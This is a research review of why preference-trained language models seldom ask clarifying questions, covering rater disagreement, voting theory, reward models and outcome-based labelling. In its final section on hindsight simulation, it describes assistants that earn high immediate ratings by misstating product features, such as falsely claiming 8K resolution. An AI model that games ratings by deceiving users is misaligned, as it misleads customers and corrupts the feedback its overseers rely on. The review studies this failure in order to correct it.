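Extra reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask more questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions about ambiguous programming tasks than the tasks required. Letting them think first improved their code but didn't lead them to ask more. Gemini-2.5-Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions to place easily confused pieces. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely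 for the researchers to establish whether they asked at the right moments.

### Vague requests in real conversations

How much this matters depends on how often vague requests go wrong. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user left something out and Claude then misread the request. In another 18.8%, the vague request was the only source of friction.

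Together, these figures mean that Claude misread a vague request in about 21% of all conversations, and that vague requests contributed to friction in about 30%. They don't directly measure how often Claude failed to ask a clarifying question. Shao and colleagues count "clarification loops" as friction, so a model that asked more questions might raise the total. A user who wanted the gold count but accepted "121" and left wouldn't be counted, because the conversation would look successful.

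The study also bears on the objection that users can correct a wrong guess. Users directly corrected the problem in 49.7% of the conversations with friction, and 61.8% of those conversations had productive outcomes. The medals example used a 95% success rate for corrections. At 62%, answering "121" and waiting for corrections would be worth 0.81 instead of 0.94, slightly less than the 0.85 for asking first. This comparison is loose because the 61.8% covers friction of every kind, including tasks beyond Claude's abilities, and because a clarifying question might also fail more often than in the example.

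A Claude model labelled the conversations and described how users responded to friction. The researchers grouped those descriptions by hand into types of response, such as direct corrections, but they saw only summaries and totals, not the conversations. They had tested their labelling instructions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each label, they compared the model's decisions with their own on ten conversations. Only 56% of the decisions matched at first, and they refined the instructions until all ten matched for every label. Anthropic (2026), which provided the data and ran the analysis, warns that results depend on how researchers word their questions and that errors are hard to catch. Some questions in its pilot programme, which included two other research groups, worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. The programme's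 contracts let Anthropic review the findings for privacy, misuse risks, confidential information and accuracy, but gave it no other say in them.

Even if the labels are accurate, they describe only what happened with Claude. They can't show whether a model trained on different preference labels would have misread fewer requests.

### The missing comparison

The Archangel models provide the best evidence that preference training is partly responsible, because they learned from human feedback and agreed with people less after preference training than before. But their training data mixed several kinds of label. For example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages. Judging replies in isolation could explain the drop in agreement, but so could the choice of prompts, a preference for longer replies or the training algorithm.

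A direct test would vary only how the labels are collected. Raters would compare a committed answer with a clarifying question, some immediately and others after seeing how the conversation continued from each. If more raters preferred the question after seeing the continuation, labels collected without it must have been missing some of the question's value. Half of the raters in each group could also be told what the asker meant, which would separate the effect of not seeing the continuation from the effect of misreading the request. Training one model on each set of labels would then show whether the difference affects behaviour.

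No published study appears to have done this. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) came closest in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*. They had crowdworkers and language models rate a system's replies for relevance, usefulness, interestingness and quality of explanation, either with or without the user's next message. The ratings differed clearly between the two conditions. In one example, the user wanted a light but thought-provoking film, and raters who saw the user's response found the system's reply less useful. Seeing what follows can evidently change how people judge a reply, but these raters scored replies one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would come to prefer a question to a direct answer.

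LLM judges can also misjudge replies when they don't see the user's later messages. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model revise faulty replies twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. They selected the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, and had a judge compare the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In cases from real conversations, the judge preferred the revision with the fix only 34% of the time when a large model had written the revisions, and 54% of the time when a smaller model had.

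The figures for real conversations are rough because a language model classified which revisions had fixed the problem, and its classifications agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The classifications were much more reliable when the researchers had planted the faults. In those cases, the judge still failed to prefer the fix in 45% of the large model's pairs. None of the pairs compared a clarifying question with an answer, but they show that a capable judge can fail to identify the reply that meets the user's need if it doesn't see what the user says next.

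Zhang, Knox and Choi designed a way to compare clarifying questions with direct answers after the conversation has continued. They say human annotators could use it, but in their experiments simulated users chose between the replies.

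## What happens when raters read the same request differently

Even if raters could see how a conversation continues, their labels might favour the wrong reply, because a label records which reply a rater prefers but not by how much. In the medals example, suppose all raters foresee the next turn, and 60% of them take "medals" to mean all medals while the other 40% take it to mean only gold. The committed answer then wins the vote 60 to 40, although it is worth only 0.60 on average and asking is worth 0.85.

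The error in this example comes from counting votes, which gives every rater equal weight however much they gain or lose. No rater has judged too early, and the raters' readings match the askers'. If the model asks for clarification, each member of the majority loses 0.15 and each member of the minority gains 0.85. Averaged over everyone, the loss is 0.09 and the gain is 0.34.

### Votes and averages

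Bradley–Terry training turns this vote into a score for the answer that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the question's. More generally, let p be the share of raters with the commonest reading and v the value of asking. Raters with that reading prefer the answer if v is below 1, and everyone else prefers the question if v is above 0. Therefore:

- by votes, the question wins if p < 0.5
- by average value, the question wins if p < v, which is 0.85 here

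If between 50% and 85% of people share the most common reading, training on votes favours answering directly, even though askers would do better with a clarifying question. Making questions less of a burden doesn't fix this. If a question always worked and reduced the value to the asker by only 0.01, the vote would still be 60 to 40, and the range in which votes favour the wrong response would grow to 50–99%. Even an answer that covers several readings could lose to "121" by the same margin if the raters who took the request to mean all medals found the extra words slightly annoying.

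Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A panel of three random raters would then choose the answer 65% of the time, which raises the margin from 0.41 to 0.61. A panel of five would choose it 68% of the time, which raises the margin to 0.77.

A small margin can also change behaviour a lot. Under the formula for the best policy, a model that was equally likely to answer or ask before training would answer 69% of the time with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.1.

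### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or reading of an ambiguous request. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

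Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters read a request differently, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their labels ranks replies by Borda count, a score from a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other replies in the pool. The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any reply any score.

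Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. When the loss is at its minimum, each reply's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one, since otherwise changing its score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as the actual win rates.

This is the same as the simple vote when there are two replies, but with more, the result depends on which other replies are in the pool. Suppose a refusal is worth 0 to everyone. All raters prefer the question to the refusal. The gold raters also value "121" at 0, so they choose between it and the refusal at random, and "121" beats the refusal 80% of the time.

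| Replies in the pool | Average win rate of "121" | Average win rate of the question |
|---|---|---|
| "121" and the question | 60% | 40% |
| The same and "46" | 60% | 50% |
| "121", the question and one refusal | 70% | 70% |
| "121", the question and two refusals | 73% | 80% |

Adding a second refusal, worded differently from the first, puts the question ahead even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which can easily produce many versions of the same reply. Real reward models also can't score every reply independently. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model with linear scores can rank a reply below another that every rater likes less.

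Counting votes can give the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the learned scores rank replies by average value if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every reply. The medals example doesn't meet that condition, because a change of reading lowers the value of "121" from 1 to 0 but leaves the value of the question at 0.85.

They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. To see why, suppose clarifying questions were so tedious that asking was worth only 0.05. The all-medals raters would still prefer the answer and the gold raters the question, so the labels would be the same. But the answer would now be the better reply on average, at 0.60 against 0.05.

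Numerical ratings can avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to ratings by least squares recovers the average value. If raters translated their values into scores from 1 to 5, "121" would average 3.4 and the question 4.4. This requires raters to use the scale the same way, and they would still have to foresee the next turn. Averaging also gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous in some settings.

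### When raters are inconsistent

So far, we have assumed that raters always choose the reply they value more. Real raters are less consistent, especially when two replies seem about equally good, and this can make votes more informative. The all-medals raters only slightly prefer "121" to the question, so they might sometimes choose the question, while the gold raters would almost never choose "121". If the all-medals raters picked "121" 80% of the time, it would get only 48% of the votes and the question would win. The two replies would tie if the all-medals raters picked "121" five times in six.

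Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analysed raters who each choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own values. They measured a method's "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. Their results depend on a number that describes how sharply raters respond to differences in value. If each rater provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly half that number. When the number is 10, any method may achieve only about a fifth of the best achievable average value. Standard RLHF can do worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with that number when training limits drift from the original model.

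In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies raters compare and the replies the original model tends to write. Without that mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Both papers describe worst cases, so they don't show how much value training typically loses on ambiguous requests.

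These positive results also require raters' inconsistency to reflect the strength of their preferences in a known way. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that developers can rely on this. They also found a limit that applies even if raters never disagree. In their version of the voting problem, the voters are queries. A model has a fixed set of strategies for producing replies and can't tell every query apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many queries where different ones would work best.

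Zhao and colleagues assume unlimited, error-free labels for every query and every pair of strategies. They also assume far more queries than strategies or distinctions the model can make between queries. They prove that for any model and any training algorithm, there is a measure of value for which the trained model falls short of the best possible one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

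The theorem doesn't show that the value of clarifying questions is such a case, but a smaller example in the paper closely resembles it. In that example, the strategy that Zhao and colleagues call a "compromise candidate" isn't the best for any query, but it has the highest total value because it is never bad. The Borda count picks another strategy, which is slightly better on two queries and much worse on the third. Two people who send the medals question with different meanings are like two queries that no model can tell apart, and asking a clarifying question is the second-best reply for both.

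Zhao and colleagues also tested a similar trade-off in reasoning. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they generated two correct solutions, one of which backtracked to check or revise earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, usually preferred the solution without backtracking. That choice is reasonable when both solutions are correct, but backtracking sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, and comparisons between correct solutions can't show this benefit.

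They suggest collecting a small amount of numerical feedback alongside the comparisons, for example by having raters flag especially bad replies. They also suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one reply is much better. In the medals example, the all-medals raters would call a tie and the gold raters would choose the clarifying question, so the question would win 40 to 0. But with a 95/5 split, the question would still win 5 to 0, although answering would be worth 0.95 and asking 0.85. Zhao and colleagues expect the tie rule to work only for a narrow range of tasks.

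### What annotators disagree about

The splits in these examples are invented. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how often real annotators disagree and why, using individual labels from two existing datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and marked whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The paper treats a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant.

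A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who train on it never see many of these cases.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers examined 100 divided pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently labelled 50 more from each, with moderate agreement (κ just under 0.6). They could assign a pair more than one cause.

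| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

"Underspecified" here means the two replies address different valid readings of the request, so the term includes what this report calls ambiguous requests. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt as if the user had logged in.

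Multiplying the shares suggests that annotators disagreed over such requests in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are rough because the samples were small, and they exclude ambiguous requests on which the annotators happened to agree. If 60% of raters have one reading and 40% the other, all four raters on a MultiPref pair will share a reading about 16% of the time. With a 90/10 split, this rises to 66%.

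Length was roughly twice as common a cause as underspecification. A divided vote therefore says little about whether a request is ambiguous.

### Reward models for divided preferences

If 60% of raters prefer one reply, a Bradley–Terry model should give it only a small lead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one reply about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. For example, they merged the annotators' labels in HelpSteer2 and trained a version of Llama-3-8B to predict the resulting scores. The average gap between its predicted scores for the two replies was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

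Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label, instead of the majority's choice, made the score gaps smaller both for pairs that divided raters and for pairs they agreed on. It didn't help the models tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

The researchers therefore had reward models predict a range of scores for each reply. In their mean-and-variance model, each reply's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A difference of less than 0.5 between two replies' rewards counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The model learns to match the proportion of annotators who gave each label. It also takes into account that a rater who likes one reply may like a similar one.

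Their second model, trained only on HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators will give a reply each score from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if the model gives high probabilities to both 1 and 5.

The table shows how well each model identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. It reports AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen pair of this kind as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed, so guessing scores 0.5.

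| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classification into scores 1–5 | not trained | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as Bradley–Terry, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. But even the best model for detecting disagreement would rate a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one that split them about a third of the time. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) similarly found only a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance in ratings, and its models often underestimated how strongly opinions were opposed.

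The earlier method in the table comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who tested it on Anthropic's crowdworker data. Some of those workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't show which. The model attributed 53% of the variation in value to the replies themselves and the rest to hidden context. The replies' share was 89% when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels alone.

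Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried scoring each reply cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its predicted score distribution, so a reply had to be acceptable under almost every hidden context. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. With cautious scoring, this fell to 13% for a model that predicted probabilities for a fixed set of scores.

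For the medals question, cautious scoring would give "121" a score of 0 because some askers want the gold count, so the clarifying question would get the highest score. The same would happen if 95% of askers wanted all medals, even though the model should just answer in that case. The rule corrects for the minority having few votes, but it would make the model ask for clarification too often.

A predicted variance can also be hard to interpret. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so pairwise labels can't determine the scale of the disagreement. They solve this by adding two coarse labels for each reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. If 84% of judgements put a reply above the lower threshold and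 50% above the higher one, the mean must lie at the higher threshold and the standard deviation must equal the distance between the thresholds. In their experiments, they got these labels from other reward models and LLM judges, so any bias in those models could carry over.

A normal distribution also fits the medals question badly, because the value of "121" is either 1 or 0 and few people would put it in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that can predict several separate peaks, and finds that they do so more often when annotators disagree more.

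A better distribution would help a developer find divided pairs, but it wouldn't determine what the model should say. Raters might disagree about "121" because they read the request differently, and about another reply because some of them dislike its length. A clarifying question would help only with the first disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest removing divided pairs from training or treating them separately. If they were removed, training would no longer favor the majority's reading by default, but the model would have fewer ambiguous requests to learn from.

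### Bias against questions and bias towards one reading

Most LLM judges also pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a judge with a widely used prompt for comparing chatbots. It chose a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it chose a winner in 57.3% of the pairs with disagreement and 64.6% of those with agreement.

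They then looked at how a judge scores different ways of handling ambiguity, using underspecified requests from CocoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. GPT-4o sorted the replies into multi-reading answers and clarifying questions, and the judge scored each reply separately out of 10. Multi-reading answers averaged 8.48 and clarifying questions 6.94.

This looks like a bias against questions, but it doesn't imply a bias towards one reading. A judge that only accepted "121" might give "121 medals, 46 of them gold" a low score, whereas this judge gave high scores to replies that covered several readings. It may have scored questions lower because it doesn't see the conversation that follows. The replies may also have differed in length and detail, which can influence judges, so the gap of 1.54 points doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

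In the PostgreSQL example, both replies commit to a reading and neither asks a clarifying question, so training on the majority's choice could favour one reading. Recruiting raters who read requests as the askers do could reduce this bias, but it wouldn't remove a bias against clarifying questions.

The researchers found a few similar cases in WildBench, a benchmark that uses real requests and an LLM judge. They used their classification model to find the 50 requests with the most divisive replies, and judged by hand that eight were underspecified. In six of these eight, one of the models asked for clarification, and that model lost in five. Six cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a developer who chose models by such a benchmark would have some reason to avoid ones that ask clarifying questions.

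### Whether labels reflect stable preferences

The vote calculation also assumes that each rater has a definite reading. A 60/40 split could mean that every rater is undecided and picks the majority answer 60% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous labels with no option to abstain can't distinguish these two cases. Such labels also can't show how many raters would have said "neither" or "it depends".

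Showing a rater the same pair twice can distinguish lasting disagreement between raters from indecision. Two raters would disagree 48% of the time in either case, but raters with fixed readings would never contradict their own earlier label, while undecided raters would do so 48% of the time. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no clear preference. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed with simulated data that developers need both repeat labels and abstentions to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, adapt replies to different users or ask for more information.

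Having the same rater label the same responses again can show that a preference is lasting, but not why the rater has it. A rater who always reads "medals" as "gold medals" and one who always dislikes short answers would both give consistent labels. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with rating instructions, where one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

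Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether many labels reflect preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant. To look for this in preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each annotator gave to similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

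The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given inconsistent scores to identical exchanges. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference formed on the spot. Only one case seemed to involve a genuine view that hadn't settled. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so these percentages don't show how many labels in the whole dataset are meaningless.

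The inconsistencies in PluriHarms were also systematic, so averaging wouldn't remove them. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether a reward model trained on the remaining labels would be better.

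None of these ratings concerned ambiguous requests, but raters might also decide what a request means while they are rating the answers. Someone who sees "121" next to the medals question may take it to mean all medals because the number fits, which would give that answer more than 60% of the vote. Removing inconsistent raters could make this worse, because a rater who notices both readings has more reason to switch between answers than one who notices only one.

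## Labels given after the conversation has continued

Raters who decide what "medals" means only after seeing the answer "121" don't represent the askers who wanted the gold count. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing what each asker wants before the model replies. If the model asks a clarifying question, each asker responds to it, sees the final answer, and judges the question by whether that answer was the one they expected. A preference given after the conversation has continued can be called an "outcome label". In the experiments, language models filled every role, including that of the askers.

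### How the labelling works

The procedure needs a query and the answers that people have recorded for it. Each distinct answer stands for one simulated asker, so the medals question has one asker who expects 121 and another who expects 46. The labelling then takes five steps:

1. A model proposes six clarifying questions. If the aim is to teach it when to ask, the researchers add a direct answer to the candidates.
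2. For each question and each asker, a user simulator reads the query, the question and the expected answer, and writes the asker's response.
3. Another model reads that exchange and gives a final answer.
4. Each candidate gets a score, which is the share of askers whose final answer exactly matches the one they expected. Direct answers get their scores the same way, except that every asker receives the same answer.
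5. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair becomes the chosen reply, and a direct answer wins a tie against a question. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

With k askers, the score of a question q is

score(q) = (1/k) · Σ EM(ŷ_i, y_i)

where y_i is the answer that asker i expects, ŷ_i is the answer that asker gets, and EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. For the medals question, the scores might look like this:

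| First reply | Asker who wants all medals gets | Asker who wants golds gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 121 | 121 | 0.5 |
| All medals or just gold? | 121 | 46 | 1 |
| The tally from the closing ceremony or the current one? | 121 | 121 | 0.5 |

The question about gold beats both other replies. The question about the date is about the wrong ambiguity and only ties with the direct answer, "121", so the tie goes to the direct answer.

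This scoring deals with all three errors in the medals example. A question gets credit for the answer it leads to, and each asker judges by their own reading. The score also averages outcomes instead of counting which reply each asker likes best. The all-medals asker gives both replies full marks because both lead to 121, so any slight preference for the quicker one doesn't count against the question.

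However, the score counts the extra turn against a clarifying question only when there is a tie. It also weights each distinct answer equally, however many people want it. If 95% of askers meant all medals, the question would still score 1 and "121" would still score 0.5, although under the penalties used earlier the model should just answer. Using human annotators would restore some information about how common each reading is. In an example on the Zhang and colleagues poster, two of three annotators who ask about the highest-paid "football" player mean soccer. With a 95/5 split, five annotators would all share a reading 77% of the time, and the direct answer would then win the tie.

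None of the candidate answers covers both readings, and this scoring would give such an answer 0. "121 medals, 46 of them gold" would satisfy both askers, but it doesn't exactly match either expected answer.

### Training and results

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, because developers had trained the chat versions on the same collection of questions. They first trained the models to imitate clarifying questions that GPT-4 had written for 8,000 queries. For half of these queries, GPT-4 worked from the answers that people had recorded in AmbigQA, and for the other half, from answers generated by Llama2.

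The guesses were useful. Llama2 scored 25.9 after imitating only the questions based on human answers, 28.3 after imitating only those based on its own guesses, and 32.8 after imitating both. The other two models gained much less from Llama2's guesses, which fits the idea that different requests are ambiguous to different models, depending on what each has learned.

These are F1 scores on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of which were ambiguous and had 3.7 answers on average. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the recorded answers that the model gave. If a model answers only "121", all of its answers are right, but it has given only half of the recorded ones, so its F1 is 67 out of 100. If the model responds with a clarifying question, an answer counts only if the model gives it to the asker who wanted it.

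| | Llama2 | Llama3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, isolated-preference reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, outcome labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, imitation only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, outcome labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

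The reward model in the third row is Starling-RM-7B-alpha, which its developers trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Using it to rank the questions helped Llama2 somewhat but made little difference to the other two models. Outcome labels beat it by 4.4 to 5.6 points. A variant that scored questions by how probable they made the expected answers came between the reward model and outcome labels for Llama3 and Gemma, but below the reward model for Llama2.

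The always-asking systems used one model to ask the question and another to give the final answer, but a chat model has to do both. Merging the two models into one lowered F1 to 28.7 for Llama2, 34.6 for Llama3 and 31.4 for Gemma. These scores are still higher than those from the reward model with two separate models.

### Choosing when to ask

The models that chose whether to ask did much worse than those that always asked, but only partly because F1 doesn't penalize the extra turn. After training on outcome labels, the Llama2 model that could choose asked a question 56% of the time. Randomly sending 56% of queries to the always-asking model and the rest to the direct-answer model would give an F1 of about 27.7, compared with 24.3 for the model that chose. Random assignment would also beat the choosing model for Llama3 and Gemma. Learning both to ask and to answer directly probably made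 the questions or the answers worse.

The choices themselves were only slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues compared them with random choices at the same rate of asking, with a prompt that told a chat model to reason about whether the query was ambiguous, and with a separate classifier trained to predict when to ask. In each case, the model trained on outcome labels then wrote the question or answer. These are the results for Llama2:

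| Who decides | Answer F1 | Direct-answer accuracy | Agreement with human ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.4 | 55.4% | 52.1% |
| Reasoning prompt | 15.6 | 60.1% | 49.2% |
| Separate classifier | 23.9 | 57.7% | 59.0% |
| Model trained on outcome labels | 24.3 | 61.9% | 53.7% |

Direct-answer accuracy measures whether the model answered immediately when the query was unambiguous and its answer would have been right. The model trained on outcome labels did best on this measure, but the classifier agreed more often with people about which queries were ambiguous. Its agreement was also higher with Gemma (56.7% against 54.3%) but lower with Llama3 (53.4% against 54.0%). These agreement rates are all unimpressive, because a system that asked a clarifying question every time would agree with the human labels on about 60% of the queries.

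Agreement with human labels is an imperfect target, however. If a model doesn't know how many gold medals were won, asking "All medals or just gold?" won't help a user who wants the gold count. A classifier that only detects ambiguity would still encourage the question, but outcome labels discourage it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why their model gave slightly better answers despite agreeing less with people.

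### What the baseline leaves untested

The reward model only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so the experiment doesn't test whether isolated labels favour direct answers over questions. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this with the models that choose whether to ask, but they didn't train a version of those models on isolated labels.

Even as a test of how well isolated labels pick out good questions, the comparison changes several things at once. Starling learned from other people's conversations and had no access to the recorded answers. The outcome labels came from the same kind of factual questions as the test, and each simulated asker knew the right answer. A fairer baseline would have the same simulated askers rank the same questions before seeing any continuation.

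The experiment also started from base models, which had no earlier preference training that could have taught them to avoid questions. It shows that outcome labels can improve the questions of a model that has just learned to ask, but not whether they would get an existing chat model to ask more often.

### Did the simulated askers give hints?

If outcome labels work by resolving ambiguity, they should help most on ambiguous queries. In fact, their advantage over the reward model was larger on unambiguous ones:

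| F1 gain from outcome labels over the reward model | Llama2 | Llama3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous queries | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Ambiguous queries | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models find the right answer even when a query has only one meaning. But the simulated asker, unlike a real one, has read the expected answer. If its response gives some of that answer away, the model will do better for a reason that wouldn't apply with real people.

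In the evaluation, where GPT-4 played the askers, the researchers guarded against this by telling it not to include the expected answer and by counting a response as a failure if the answer appeared in it. But the filter catches only the complete answer. In one example, the query was "When did the sea of monsters movie come out?" The model asked whether this meant the film released in 2013 or the one released in 2022, and the simulated asker chose 2013. The model then gave the right date, 7 August 2013, whereas the direct-answer model had said 26 March 2010. Someone who wants to know when a film came out probably couldn't have supplied the year.

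Other hints are subtler. When asked which islands of Micronesia it meant, the simulator replied all the "islands and islets", and the recorded answer was "607 islands and islet". For a question about the winner of the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, the simulator referred to "the individuals", suggesting more than one winner. A third kind of example has no obvious hint. The model asked which platform a question about a video game episode referred to, got the reply "all platforms", and gave the right release date, which the direct-answer model had got wrong. Some of the improvement over direct answers may therefore come from using a different model for the final answer, or from giving it more text. That can't explain the improvement over the reward model, since both systems used the same model for the final answer.

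Hints could also affect what the model learns. About 90% of the questions in the training collection have only one distinct recorded answer, so each of those queries had a single simulated asker. With no disagreement between askers to resolve, the best clarifying question is the one whose response leads the answering model to the recorded answer. Many of these queries may still be ambiguous, but a question that offers two possible years and lets the simulator pick one would score very well. Zhang and colleagues describe the filter only for the evaluation, where it wouldn't stop the model from learning to ask such questions.

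*Flipping the Dialogue (2025)* found a related problem with assistant models that play users. When the researchers gave instruction-tuned Llama models a user's general intent and had them write the user's messages, about 25% of the first message overlapped with the intent. Models trained specifically on users' messages copied less and wrote more like real people. The simulators in this study were given intents rather than answers, but a simulator that tends to repeat its instructions may reveal the answer if the instructions include it.

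AmbigQA's rewritten questions could be used to test how much the hints matter. The simulator could read "How many gold medals did the US win in the 2016 Olympics?" instead of the answer, so it would know what the asker wants but not the number. On unambiguous queries, it would know nothing beyond the query itself. If the gain on those queries disappeared, most of it must have come from hints.

### Ratings after the consequences

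Liang and colleagues also delay the judgement, but they wait for the result of a decision instead of an answer to a question. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer compares two conversations only after learning whether the product met its needs. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

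The simulated outcome has to be independent of what the assistant said. If the assistant's claim that a television has 8K resolution could influence the simulation, the assistant could still raise its reward by lying. Liang and colleagues therefore allow the outcome model to be inaccurate, as long as the assistant can't influence its mistakes. On their scale, a product that fails the requirement is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. The average value of the purchases was 0.18 with the 70B model, 0.12 when they replaced it with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

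They also prove that the rater doesn't need to see every later consequence. Suppose each step is worth γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at any step lies between r_min and r_max. If the rater sees N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1 if the rater sees none of the later steps and 0.125 if they see three. For the medals question, most of the value of asking appears in the next reply, so a short continuation should be enough. A request for a travel plan might need a much longer one.

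Liang and colleagues then gave 200 human participants a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had them shop with an assistant trained on either immediate or delayed ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
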